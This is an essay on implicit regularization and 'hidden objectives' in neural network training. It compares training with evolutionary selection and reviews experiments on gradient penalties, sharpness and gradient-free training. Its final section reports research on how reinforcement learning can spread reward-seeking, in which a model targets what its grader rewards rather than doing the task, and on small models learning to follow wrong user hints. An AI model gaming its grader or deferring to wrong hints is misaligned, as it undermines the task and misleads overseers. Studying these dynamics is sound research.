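If mutations are so rare that each one spreads through the population or disappears before the next arrives, then most of the time everyone has the same genotype, and the population moves from one genotype to another. If mutation rates are also equal in both directions, the long-run probability of finding the population at genotype g is proportional to e^(βf(g)), where f is the logarithm of fitness. According to *Mount Fuji's stubby peak* (2026), β is twice the effective population size in the standard model. In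 the analogy with statistical physics, log fitness corresponds to negative energy and population size to inverse temperature.

These probabilities maximize the free fitness, which is

average of f + (1/β) × entropy,

where the entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over genotypes. The shortfall from the maximum is 1/β times the relative entropy between the current and long-run probabilities. As in the random processes that Brooks and Maas discuss, this relative entropy always falls, so free fitness always rises.

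Suppose one genotype has a log fitness 0.01 higher than each of 1,000 others, and mutation on its own favours none of them. With an effective population size of 100, β is 200 and the best genotype has a weight of e² ≈ 7.4, against 1,000 for the others combined, so the population has the best genotype less than 1% of the time. With an effective population size of 1,000, the weight is e²⁰, about 485 million, and the population almost always has the best genotype. *A coarse-grained biophysical model of sequence evolution* describes the general effect as a bias toward traits that many genetic sequences encode.

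This is an objective in a fairly strong sense, because anyone can write it down from the fitnesses, the mutation rates and the population size, and it rises to its maximum. But it describes probabilities, so a single population can move to a worse genotype at any time without contradicting it. The conditions are also strict, and Rao and Leibler (2022) show in *Evolutionary dynamics, evolutionary forces, and robustness* that a fitness landscape alone can't describe some evolutionary forces.

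An analogue of free fitness for training would need a different argument from the one used for evolution. The two processes are similar in that many settings of a network's parameters encode the same function, just as many sequences encode the same trait, and random minibatches add noise to training as chance does to evolution in small populations. But if a network can fit every example, the minibatch noise vanishes at the zero-loss solutions, and training can stop there for good. Chance never stops changing a finite population, which is why evolution has a long-run distribution over all the genotypes.

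### Implicit regularization in a population

The closest formal link between the two subjects is the replicator equation, a basic model of selection in which each type's frequency is multiplied by its fitness in every generation and then rescaled so that the frequencies add up to 1. The diagonal networks have a simpler relative with wᵢ = xᵢ², for which gradient flow gives

dwᵢ/dt = −4wᵢ ∂L/∂wᵢ.

Each weight grows or shrinks in proportion to its current size, as a type's frequency does under selection. The parametrization commutes, and its potential is Σ wᵢ(ln wᵢ − 1).

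Rappeport and Nitzan (2025), in *Fitness and Overfitness*, use a different equivalence, which is that the replicator equation has the same form as Bayesian updating. Bayesian updating multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how well the hypothesis predicted the latest evidence. Bayesian learning tends to avoid hypotheses too complex for the data, so they asked whether selection also tends to avoid organisms that are too complex.

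In their main simulations, an organism is a rule that turns three environmental cues into three features of its body or behaviour. The rule is a table of nine numbers, and its complexity is how many of those numbers can be nonzero. The environment has an ideal rule with its own complexity, and an organism is fitter the closer its response is to the ideal one, apart from some random noise. Each level of complexity starts with 2,000 random rules. Rules do not mutate, and complexity does not reduce fitness.

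In any single generation, the fittest organism usually belonged to the most complex class, but after 1,000 generations the winner typically had the same complexity as the environment. In complex classes, each generation's best member was often a new one that happened to suit the latest cues and noise, and it did poorly in the next generation. Simple classes couldn't match the ideal rule closely enough. When the ideal rule itself kept changing, selection favoured organisms less complex than the environment, because the best members of complex classes took longer to become common. Small neural networks showed the same trends, but the winner's complexity didn't exactly match the environment's.

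Rappeport and Nitzan call this implicit regularization, since nothing in the model penalizes complexity. It differs from implicit regularization in training because the competing types don't tie. The type with the highest average log fitness wins in the long run. That is an ordinary objective, so no hidden one is needed. A rule with nine adjustable numbers could equal the ideal five-number rule if the other four were zero, but few of the 2,000 random rules come close. The preference for moderate complexity therefore depends partly on how Rappeport and Nitzan drew the initial population.

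If two types have the same fitness in every generation, selection favors neither, and the replicator equation keeps the ratio of their frequencies at its initial value. The outcome therefore depends on the starting point, much as in least squares. Rappeport and Nitzan's model also leaves out recombination and frequency-dependent fitness, the two complications that did most to defeat general claims about fitness maximization, so their result also holds under stated conditions.

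## Whether an estimated hidden objective can stand in for the training procedure

If a hidden objective is more than a description, it should be possible to measure it, and adding it to the loss should have the same effect as whatever produced it. In the substitution test, researchers remove the source of an implicit regularization, such as large steps, add the proposed objective as an explicit regularizer, and check whether training gives the same result. Least squares trained from the origin passes, because a penalty on the norm selects the same weights as its strength goes to zero. For most networks, no theorem establishes whether the substitution works, so researchers have to run the test.

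### Replacing large steps with a gradient penalty

To first order, gradient descent with step size η behaves like gradient flow with an added penalty of (η/4)‖∇L‖². Very small steps with that penalty in the loss should therefore have the same effect as larger steps without it. We can check this in the model with loss ½(ab − 1)², starting from (2, 0):

| Step size η being replaced | a² + b² after gradient flow | After gradient descent | After gradient flow with the penalty |
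|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.472 | 4.324 | 4.409 |
| 0.05 | 4.472 | 4.448 | 4.452 |

The penalty reproduces about 42% of the larger step's effect and 82% of the smaller step's. It is a better substitute when steps are smaller, but smaller steps also have less effect to reproduce.

Barrett and Dherin tried much stronger penalties in this kind of model, equivalent to steps so large that gradient descent would diverge, and training ended in the flattest part of the solution curve. They also added the penalty to the loss of a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and its test accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs rose by more than 12%. They treated this as a control, since changing the step size may also change other things that affect accuracy. If the penalty alone had not helped, their explanation of why large steps help would have been in doubt. But a gain in accuracy doesn't show that the penalty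 and large steps lead to the same network.

In a more exact test, Smith and colleagues trained a small Wide-ResNet, another image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs with minibatches of 32 and a constant step size. The best step size for test accuracy was 2⁻⁶. They then cut the step size to 2⁻⁹ and added the penalty on minibatch gradients, with an adjustable strength λ in place of η. Test accuracy improved, and the best λ was also 2⁻⁶. This agreement is better evidence than the improvement, because many penalties might improve accuracy a little, but the theory specifies how strong this one should be.

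They also found that, without the penalty, the best step size for test accuracy was 16 times the best one for training accuracy. With λ at 2⁻⁶, the two were equal. Large steps thus helped test accuracy less once the penalty was explicit, as we would expect if both work in the same way, since the benefits of unrelated mechanisms should add up.

Smith and colleagues also weakened the implicit regularization directly. Instead of taking one step of size η on each minibatch, they took n steps of size η/n before moving to the next. To first order, the total movement and the randomness from the minibatches stay the same, but the implicit penalty shrinks by a factor of n. On a larger Wide-ResNet, the best test accuracy fell from 93.5% with n = 1 to 88.8% with n = 16, even though n = 16 meant 16 times as many updates. Part of the drop occurred because repeated steps on one minibatch were stable only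 at smaller step sizes. The result still counts against the common view that large steps help mainly by making training noisier.

### Replacing the minibatches

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives an intuitive reason why minibatches might help. If snow appears only behind huskies, a network can use the snow as a shortcut for identifying them, but a minibatch without a husky in snow doesn't reinforce that shortcut. If minibatches help mainly through the penalty in the modified loss, adding that penalty should also help when every update uses all the photographs.

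Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, tried this with a ResNet-18 and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They began with ordinary minibatch training, switched to the full data set, and then added one change after another:

| Procedure | Updates | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| Minibatches of 128 images | 117,000 | 95.70% |
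| Full data set | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full data set, longer training | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with a cap on the size of the gradient | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with the gradient penalty and a doubled step size | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The penalty in the last row applies to the gradients of fixed blocks of 32 images. Doubling the step size without the penalty lowered accuracy slightly, to 93.75%.

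The final accuracy matched minibatch training almost exactly, but the penalty added only about 2 of the 20 percentage points between the two methods. Longer training and the cap on the gradient closed most of the gap by letting the full-data method lower the loss properly. The penalty still removed about 30% of the remaining errors. With the same settings, the full procedure also matched or beat minibatch training on three deeper networks.

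In another run, Geiping and colleagues removed all randomness from training by using a fixed set of altered copies of the images, ten times the size of the original data set. Accuracy was 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for minibatch training on the same images. So leaving some images out of each update isn't essential for good performance on CIFAR-10, though it may still contribute in ordinary training.

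When they added the penalty to minibatch training, accuracy rose only from 95.70% to 95.81%. They take this as a sign that minibatch training already had the penalty's effect. That is plausible, though with accuracy already near 96%, there may be little room for any penalty to help. They also note that the theory doesn't guarantee success at the step sizes they used, so their result supports the penalty more than the derivation behind it.

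All these experiments compare accuracies, which is a weak form of the substitution test because two networks that each misclassify about 4.3% of the images could disagree on as many as 8.6% of them.

### Estimating a penalty from a trained network

The gradient penalty came from a calculation that someone did before the experiments. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler and colleagues try to work backwards from the results of training instead. Their method, gradient matching, assumes that the final weights minimize the loss L plus an unknown penalty R. At a minimum the two gradients must cancel, so

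∇R = −∇L.

One picks a family of penalties with adjustable coefficients and finds the coefficients that best satisfy this equation. Suppose the model with the single input (1, 2) and target 5 ended training at (0.83, 1.67). Its output is then 4.17, which is 0.83 below the target, so −∇L is 0.83 × (1, 2). The ridge penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² has the gradient λ × (0.83, 1.67). The two match when λ = 1, and the penalty with that coefficient does produce these weights.

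Rudoler and colleagues distinguish two ways an estimated penalty can succeed. If the true penalty is known, the estimate should equal it. If the true penalty is unknown, one can remove the source of the implicit regularization, retrain with the estimated penalty and check whether this recovers the original weights.

They first tested the method on ReLU networks they had trained with known mixtures of ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties. The estimates were accurate for penalties of intermediate strength. Very weak penalties hardly affected training, so there was little to measure. Very strong ones pushed most weights close to zero, where the smoothed ℓ1 penalty they used is indistinguishable from an ℓ2 penalty.

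Next they estimated the effect of finite steps in networks that classify handwritten digits from MNIST. They compared single steps of gradient descent with a precise simulation of gradient flow over the same time, and recovered the coefficient η/4. They call this a calibration check. A Taylor expansion already guarantees the coefficient for small enough steps, so a mismatch at those step sizes would have meant the estimator was faulty.

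Gradient matching can't detect the kind of hidden objective that breaks ties between zero-loss solutions. At such a solution ∇L is zero, so the best match is no penalty. After least-squares training from the origin, gradient matching at (1, 2) gives a ridge coefficient of zero, even though (1, 2) has the smallest norm of any solution. The updates don't reveal the objective either, because each one is exactly −η∇L and there is no deviation to attribute to a penalty. Gradient matching can find a regularization only if that regularization stops training short of the minimum or makes the updates depart from a reference path.

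### A wrong penalty that gives the right weights

Early stopping, the practice of ending training before the loss has reached its minimum, does leave something to measure. In the model with one input, gradient descent from the origin with a step size of 0.1 passes through (0.5, 1), (0.75, 1.5) and (0.875, 1.75). These are the exact minima of the loss plus a ridge penalty with λ = 5, 1.67 and 0.71. Alnur Ali and colleagues derived the general rule for linear regression. After t steps from the origin, stopping has the same effect as a quadratic penalty whose strength, in a direction where the loss has curvature s, is

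s / ((1 − ηs)^(−t) − 1).

With several weights, these strengths form a symmetric matrix. Rudoler and colleagues tried to recover this matrix in a regression with ten weights, where it has 55 free entries. One trained model gives only ten equations, one per weight, so they combined ten models trained on the same inputs with different targets and recovered the theoretical matrix exactly.

They also fitted a matrix from a single model by assuming it was diagonal, which left ten unknowns for ten equations. This matrix differed from the theoretical one, but when they used it as an explicit penalty and trained without early stopping, they got exactly the same weights as before.

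If a penalty's gradient cancels the gradient of the loss at the trained weights, those weights are a stationary point of the sum of the loss and the penalty. In linear regression with a quadratic penalty, they are also the only minimum, as long as the sum curves upward in every direction. The penalty doesn't have to be correct at any other weights.

A two-weight example shows the problem. After two steps of gradient descent, the weights are (0.75, 1.5), which minimize the loss plus a ridge penalty with λ = 5/3. If we add ½(2w₁ − w₂)² to the penalty, the same weights still minimize the total, because the extra term is zero there and never negative. Both penalties therefore pass the substitution test on these data. If the input changes to (2, 1) and the target stays at 5, two steps of gradient descent lead to (1.5, 0.75). Minimizing the loss plus the ridge penalty gives exactly these weights,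 but including the extra term gives (1.03, 1.36).

So recovering the weights from one data set doesn't identify the objective. A substitution test is much more demanding if the tester fixes the penalty, or a rule for calculating it, and then changes the data. The ten models recovered the right matrix because each new set of targets ruled out some of the wrong matrices.

### Dropout and the ridge penalty

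Dropout switches off random hidden units during training. In linear models it acts much like a ridge (ℓ2) penalty whose strength adapts to the data, so a ridge penalty is a natural first guess for its effect in deeper networks. Rudoler and colleagues trained 480 MNIST classifiers of different depths, widths and dropout rates and fitted one ridge coefficient to each. In the narrower networks, the coefficient rose sharply at high dropout rates. But the fits were poor, and the ridge penalty accounted for only a small part of the loss gradient.

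They then ran the substitution test on ten networks with three hidden layers and a dropout rate of 0.3. Each retraining run began from the original starting weights and used no dropout.

| Training | Median test accuracy |
|---|---|
| With dropout | 98.345% |
| Without dropout or a penalty | 97.86% |
| With the fitted ridge penalty instead of dropout | 97.85% |

The replacement did worse than the dropout network in all ten pairs, and the two gave different answers on about 1.7% of the test images. The fitted coefficients were around one billionth, so retraining with them was practically the same as retraining with no penalty. All the networks classified every training image correctly, which leaves very small loss gradients for the method to match. The method therefore probably failed in part because it cannot detect objectives at zero loss.

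The failure shows that the fitted ridge penalty cannot replace dropout in these networks. Dropout may still have a hidden objective outside the family of objectives that Rudoler and colleagues tried, perhaps one that depends on the hidden units' activity.

### Penalties that change during training

In the early-stopping example, the equivalent ridge coefficient fell from 5 to 0.71 within three steps. Each stopping time has its own penalty, so no single penalty describes the whole run. The gradient penalty has the same problem when engineers reduce the step size during training, as they usually do to get the best accuracy. Smith and colleagues point out that the modified loss then changes too. Geiping and colleagues built such a change into their explicit penalty by tying its strength to the current step size.

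Gradient matching allows a separate estimate at every checkpoint, which can be a useful record of how a run develops. In the dropout networks, the fitted coefficient fell steeply early in training and more slowly later. But as with the losses that Rosca and Deisenroth redefine at each step, a good fit means little unless the coefficients follow a rule. Early stopping and finite steps have such rules, which determine all the coefficients from the step size and, for early stopping, the curvature of the loss.

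A changing penalty weakens the optimality explanation even when the rule is correct. The weights after two steps are optimal for λ = 1.67, and the weights after three steps are optimal for λ = 0.71. To explain either set of weights as optimal, we must first say when training stopped, and much of the explanation then comes from the stopping time.

### Equally flat networks that behave differently

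A substitution can also lower the proposed objective without explaining why the network does well. Sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves upward around a solution, is a popular candidate for a hidden objective because several training methods tend to reduce it. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) introduced a training method, SAM, that seeks low loss and low sharpness together.

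Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, tested whether low sharpness explains good performance. Their inputs are lists of 30 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on 100 examples with SAM and found three different outcomes:

| Network | Do all the flattest zero-loss solutions do well on new data? | Does SAM find one that does? |
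|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes, given enough examples | Yes |
| With biases | No | No |
| With biases and a simplified form of layer normalization, which rescales the hidden signals | No | Yes |

The failures are possible because, with squared error, the sharpness of a zero-loss solution depends only on how sensitive the network's outputs on the training examples are to changes in its parameters. A network with biases can memorize the training examples by giving each one its own hidden unit and returning zero for every other input. Such a network has learned nothing about the rule, but it is as flat as any zero-loss solution can be. A network with four active hidden units that computes the correct product everywhere is equally flat.

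In the third case, the hidden objective is low sharpness. It can't explain why SAM reaches a network that has learned the rule, because some networks that memorize the examples are just as flat. Something else about training must determine which kind of network SAM reaches. Sharpness therefore fails the test that Dauber and colleagues proposed.

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) studies larger networks, mainly transformers, the type behind most language models. It reports that sharpness doesn't track performance on new data well, but does track training settings such as the step size, which can help or hurt performance depending on the task. A correlation between flatness and accuracy in one set of experiments may therefore only reflect the step sizes the experimenters chose.

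### What an intervention can establish

Defenders of hidden objectives can reply that the substitution tests are interventions, and that scientists usually establish causes by intervening. In the philosopher James Woodward's general account of causal explanation, X is a cause of Y if changing X while holding other things fixed changes Y. By this standard, Smith and colleagues have good evidence that penalizing minibatch gradients improves test accuracy in the network they studied, because they added the penalty and varied its strength while keeping the step size fixed.

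Their evidence also partly supports the claim that large steps help through the same mechanism as the penalty. The penalty worked best at the predicted strength, large steps helped less once it was present, and accuracy fell when they suppressed the implicit version. Together, these results are much stronger evidence than showing only that the penalty can replace large steps.

It can be compared with an explanation that has no hidden objective. Zhao describes the benefit of stochastic gradient descent as stability, meaning that replacing one training example changes the result only slightly. If two runs use the same random order, they can begin to drift apart only when the replaced example comes up. For convex, smooth losses whose slope is at most K, and N training examples, the resulting difference in loss on any example is on average at most

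(2K²/N) × (the sum of all the step sizes).

This limit gets worse with larger steps, while the gradient penalty gets stronger. The two accounts don't strictly conflict, because the formula gives only an upper limit and deep networks aren't convex. But the gradient penalty can explain why larger steps improved test accuracy in the experiments of Smith and colleagues, which is hard to explain by stability.

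Even so, the interventions don't identify a single objective. In the model with weights a and b, a² + b² is the squared norm of the weights, the curvature of the loss across the solution curve and, up to a constant factor, the ratio of the gradient penalty to the loss. Lowering one of these at a solution lowers them all, so no experiment on that model can show which of them matters. In larger networks, one of the three can change without the others, and a penalty that lowered only one of them would be a fairer test than any comparison with an unpenalized network.

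Even if training with an explicit penalty produces networks like those from ordinary training, that doesn't show that the implicit penalty shaped the ordinary ones. Similarly, a breeder who selects for white shells could produce snails that look like those on a windy coast without showing that selection for whiteness produced the wild ones. We know more about training than biologists know about the snails, because the implicit penalty follows from the update rule to first order. But we can't vary the implicit penalty on its own, because its strength depends on the step size.

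## Whether being optimal for a hidden objective makes a mechanism an adaptation

If a trained network minimizes a hidden objective that someone specified in advance and confirmed on new data, we can call the network optimal by that criterion. To call a mechanism inside it an adaptation, we would also have to show that the mechanism is there because of what it does. A distinction from the philosophy of biology helps with this, and it leads to different answers for the norm and the margin.

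### Selection of and selection for

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Sober describes a toy that sorts balls by size. A child shakes a tube divided into levels, and the holes get smaller from each level to the next, so only the smallest balls reach the bottom. The smallest balls happen to be green, and no others are. Painting a ball a different color would not change where it ends up. There is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size, because balls get through the holes by being small.

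Only selection for a feature makes it an adaptation. Natural selection favoured haemoglobin for carrying oxygen, and red blood came with it.

Buckman argues in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that, under a few assumptions, evolution approaches gradient descent, because the expected change in any trait follows the gradient of fitness. If many copies of a network's weights were each altered slightly at random, and copies with a lower loss left more descendants, the population's average would move in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. Gradient descent moves the weights in the same direction without producing copies to select among, so a training run needs only one set of weights at a time.

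In *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, Erden (2025) locates the variants inside a single network. A large network starts with many random patterns of weights, and gradient descent strengthens those that reduce the error and weakens the others. Unlike in evolution, nothing renews the variation, so this selection happens only once.

On either account, training favours weights because they lower the loss. If it strengthened an edge detector for that reason, the edge detector is an adaptation in something close to the usual sense.

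By contrast, there is no selection for a small norm in the model with the single input (1, 2) and target 5. Training from the origin passes through the weights (0.5, 1), where the output is 2.5. Of two hypothetical variants near that point, (0.6, 1.2) has an output of 3 and (0.4, 0.8) an output of 2. The longer one has the lower loss, so selection would favour larger norms all the way to (1, 2). Variants that differ from (0.5, 1) only along (2, −1) all have the same output, so selection would not favour any of them over the others. Among nearby variants, then, there isn't even selection of a small norm.

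In a real population, chance would also move the weights along (2, −1), a direction in which gradient descent never moves them. All solutions on the line do equally well, so nothing would bring the weights back, and the minimum-norm result would fail.

### A spandrel with an optimality description

The small norm therefore looks like a spandrel. It follows from the update rule and the starting point, just as the triangles in Venice follow from the dome and the arches. The only difference is that we can also describe the small norm as an optimum.

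Biology has by-products like this too. A droplet of fat inside a cell is round, and a sphere has the smallest surface area for its volume, so one can predict the shape of a droplet of any size by minimizing its surface area. But surface tension makes the droplet round, and we don't conclude from its shape that natural selection favored round droplets.

A by-product can be useful, and a small norm may well help a model on new data. But if nobody consults held-out data during the run, performance on new data doesn't affect the updates, so it can't be why training kept the weights small.

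The margin, on the other hand, does affect the loss. With the label-signed examples (1, 0) and (0, 2), the max-margin direction is (2, 1). The direction (1, 1) also classifies both examples correctly, but with a smaller margin. The exponential loss for weights of equal length is:

| Length of the weights | Loss in the direction (2, 1) | Loss in the direction (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
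| 10 | 0.00026 | 0.00085 |

The direction with the smaller margin has the lower loss until the weight vector reaches a length of about 3.2, after which the direction with the larger margin does. So training favours a large margin only where a large margin lowers the loss. With a loss such as 1/z, training can converge to a direction with a poor margin.

Selection normally favors a trait as a means to fitness. Sharp eyesight, for example, evolves where it raises fitness and can disappear in caves, where it doesn't. Training likewise selects for a large margin in a classifier trained for long enough, but only because a larger margin lowers the loss. The margin is therefore a reasonable candidate for an adaptation that serves the loss in the training code. This is awkward for the view that hidden objectives restore adaptationist explanation, because training doesn't select for the norm, which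 is the criterion separate from the loss.

### Optimality without a selection history

Someone who wants to explain networks by optimality can accept all this and reply that optimality explanations do not need a selection history. On Rice's account, it is enough that the endpoint depends on the data in the way the criterion describes.

A well-known test in biology seems to support the reply. As Novick describes it, Orzack and Sober count natural selection as a sufficient explanation of a trait if adding other factors, such as mutation, migration and chance, would not significantly improve the optimality model's predictions. The minimum-norm model would pass an equivalent test, because it makes its prediction without using the step size or momentum. Yet nothing in training selected for a small norm. Passing the test therefore doesn't show whether an optimum was selected or is a by-product,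 unless we already have reason to think that selection acts on the quantity in the model. Orzack and Sober have such a reason, because the quantity in their model is fitness.

Novick objects that the test treats questions about outcomes as more important than questions about processes, and illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Mingjun Zhang. One species lives in partly separate groups. By chance, one group passes through a series of less fit forms, until selection can take it the rest of the way to a better one. Migrants then carry the new form to the other groups. Another species lives as a single well-mixed population that has all the same variants from the start, and selection spreads the best one. An optimality model gives the same answer for both species, although only the first needed chance to reach the better form.

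Whether a mechanism is present because of what it does is a question about the process that produced it. The reply therefore saves optimality explanations of networks but doesn't make them adaptationist. Novick proposes a rule that leads to the same conclusion: a claim isn't adaptationist if adaptationism's rivals could accept it. One such rival is structuralism, which explains the forms of organisms by how they can develop. A structuralist could accept that gradient descent ends at the solution with the smallest norm, because the geometry of the updates explains this.

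### Would most zero-loss solutions have served?

A hidden objective might still explain why a network does well on new data, even if training didn't select for it, but only if a typical zero-loss solution would do worse. According to the volume hypothesis, this isn't true of many networks, because good zero-loss solutions take up far more of the parameter space than bad ones. Almost any method that reaches zero loss would then find a good one.

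*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* describes an early test that trained one image classifier with 13 optimizers, 11 of them gradient methods. All 13 networks did far better on new data than a linear model, which suggests that the shape of the loss matters more than the choice of optimizer. But a linear model is easy to beat, and the results did vary between optimizers.

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues went further and trained networks without gradients. One of their methods, guess-and-check, draws random weights until a draw classifies every training example correctly. They tested it on LeNet, a small image classifier with more than 10,000 parameters, using two classes of digits or photographs and between 2 and 32 training images. The gradient-free methods reached about the same test accuracy as stochastic gradient descent, even though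 some networks with no training errors do poorly on test data.

The training sets had to be tiny, because if random networks labelled images as if by coin flip, fitting 32 images would take about four billion guesses on average. The experiments therefore can't show whether guessing would do as well as gradient descent on 50,000 images.

A short calculation shows why guessing can work. Suppose a fraction p of the weight settings in some bounded region compute the right function. These settings fit any correctly labelled training set. A setting that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits n random examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so on average the settings with at least that error rate that still fit the data fill at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of the region. This is much smaller than p once n is well above ln(1/p)/ε. Even if p is e^(−1000), after 20,000 examples the settings that compute the right function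 outnumber those that fit the data but have an error rate above 5% by more than 100 billion to one.

So the number of examples needed depends on p. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, bound the corresponding volume for ReLU networks when a small network of width w and depth d could compute the target. A network of larger width W and depth D can reproduce the small one in a great many ways, and small changes to its weights barely affect the output. If we pick a zero-loss network of the larger size uniformly at random, its error rate is with high probability at most of order

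wdWD / n,

ignoring logarithms and constants. Here an error means missing the target by more than a chosen tolerance. With W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 2, the bound is 200,000/n, although the large network has about nine million weights.

The guarantee weakens quickly if some labels are wrong. Madhow and Wang show that the bound then grows to roughly W times the fraction of wrong labels. For a network of width 1,000, the bound is useful only if fewer than about one label in a thousand is wrong.

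For some models, guessing is provably worse than gradient descent. In matrix factorization, guess-and-check gets worse as the factors get wider and better as their number grows. For example, if a two-by-two table has 1 and 2 in the top row, 3 in the bottom left and an empty last cell, the lowest-rank completion puts a 6 in that cell. In a product of two very wide random matrices, each entry is a sum of many independent terms and the entries become almost independent, so knowing three of them is practically no help in predicting the fourth. A product of many random matrices is usually close to rank 1, so a deep factorization that fits the three visible entries is likely to have something near 6 in the last cell.

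Least squares is another case where a typical solution won't do, because the zero-loss solutions disagree so widely about new inputs.

When most zero-loss solutions would have worked well, though, we don't need a hidden objective to explain why the network does well, since even the competitive set for a constant function consists mostly of good solutions. The objective may still explain why training reached one good solution rather than another. But that solution's usefulness is then no evidence that anything selected it for being useful, because most of the alternatives would have been useful too.

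### Selection among training methods

Engineers also select training methods by trying different optimizers, losses and architectures, then keeping and building on the ones that work. A bias toward small norms could therefore be an adaptation of the training method even if no individual run selects for a small norm.

Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, develop this idea by treating each year's conference papers as a generation. The algorithms vary, new papers inherit features from older ones, and some features spread while others die out. For example, the ReLU has become more common as the older tanh function has become less so. They argue that over many generations the field has built up biases that suit the problems people actually have. No learning method is better than the others over all possible problems, so good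 biases need an explanation, and they find it in this history.

On their account, training a network corresponds to an organism's development. Genes don't specify where every blood vessel goes. Vessels grow toward cells that signal a need for oxygen, so they can adjust when the body's shape changes. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in a network, similarly adjusts weights to the data. Natural selection explains why vessels respond to oxygen signals, but not why a particular vessel in someone's left hand takes its route. If training is like this, a trained network's small norm or large margin results from an evolved way of developing, and the individual mechanism needn't be an adaptation even if the training method is.

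This account doesn't require anyone to have understood the bias. Engineers used the logistic loss long before Soudry and colleagues proved that it leads to the largest margin, and they could have kept it because the classifiers trained with it did well. But they could also have kept it because it was convenient to optimize, in which case the large margin was a side effect. Minibatches take less computation to process than the full data set, and that alone would explain their popularity. Adam's tendency to favor large gradients early in training is even less likely to be the reason people chose it.

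The choice of training step size is the best example of selection for a bias. Engineers often compare several step sizes and keep the one with the highest accuracy on held-out data, so performance on new data influences the choice. In experiments by Smith and colleagues, larger steps lost their advantage in test accuracy once the gradient penalty was added explicitly. This separated the effect of step size from the effect of the penalty, and it suggests that an engineer who picks a larger step for its test accuracy is selecting for its implicit regularization, knowingly or not.

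The evidence is weaker for the field as a whole. Kaznatcheev and Kording call their account qualitative and say that nobody yet knows what corresponds to genes. They also leave open what the selective pressures are. Benchmarks and the research community's standards both affect which methods survive, so a method's spread alone doesn't show that it spread because of its bias.

### Traits that spread in reinforcement learning

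Selection is easier to study in reinforcement learning because the variants are answers the model actually produces, and the experimenter decides how to reward them. A common method for language models samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, track how common a trait becomes, using an equation that George Price devised for evolution. Let s be an answer's score for the trait, and let ω be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average score changes by

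Cov(ω, s) + E(ω Δs).

The covariance is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to gain probability. The other term measures changes in the scores and is zero when the score depends only on the prompt and the answer.

Suppose a model gives four answers with equal probability. Two are correct and begin with a greeting, and the other two are wrong and don't. An update raises the probability of each correct answer to 0.35 and lowers that of each wrong one to 0.15, so ω is 1.4 for the correct answers and 0.6 for the wrong ones. The covariance between ω and greeting is 0.2, and the share of answers with greetings rises from 50% to 70%. But the covariance would be the same if the reward had been for greetings instead of correctness. The covariance measures selection of a trait, and we can't call that selection for the trait without knowing what caused the reward.

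In their simplest experiment, Soubki and colleagues knew the cause because they had built it in. They used an artificial model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Every answer had a hidden quality, which alone determined its chance of a reward, and a label that could be correlated with that quality. The label became rarer when the correlation was negative and spread when it was positive, which is a clear case of selection of a trait without selection for it.

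They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a hint from the user in each prompt and a reward only for correct answers. The hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. After 100 updates, models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a test. Models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints, showed almost no such effect.

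Soubki and colleagues count this as hitchhiking because the reward is not defined in terms of hints. By Sober's distinction, it looks more like selection for following hints. With four options, a guess is right 25% of the time, so a model that can't do the sum doubles its success rate by following hints that are right half the time. Following the hint caused the reward, and the habit didn't spread where it was no better than guessing. A property's absence from the stated reward or loss therefore doesn't show that training didn't select for it.

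The same question arises about their opening example, the long-tailed widowbird. They describe its tail as correlated with fitness without contributing to it. Yet in the 1982 experiment they cite, males had more mating success when a researcher lengthened their tails with glued-on feathers, which is good evidence of selection for long tails.

A third experiment tracked 15 internal features of a language model while it learned to solve word problems. Features that were initially more active in correct answers generally became more active, and those more active in wrong answers generally became less active. The estimated covariance matched the measured changes with a correlation of 0.98. Since Price's equation is true by definition, the match shows that the estimates were accurate, but it doesn't show what any feature did. To find out whether training selected for a feature, one could switch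 it off and see whether the reward falls.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, studies which pressures in training make a trait more common. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring those pressures, so that researchers can test claims about them that had rested on qualitative argument. One trait of interest is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward instead of simply doing the task. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

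*Physics of RL* makes a similar prediction using a toy model. Every task can reinforce a strategy that works on all of them, such as reward-seeking, whereas a habit that suits one task is reinforced only on that task. In the model, reward-seeking can therefore become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is diverse enough. The rarer it is, the more diversity it needs, and this relationship is close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

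This is a claim about selection for a trait, since it names the effect that makes the trait spread and a condition that an experimenter can vary. Researchers at Apollo and OpenAI had reported that one model sided more with its grader as reinforcement learning went on. In the blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. One failed replication on a different model can't refute the general prediction about training diversity, but it means that reinforcement learning doesn't reliably produce reward-seeking.
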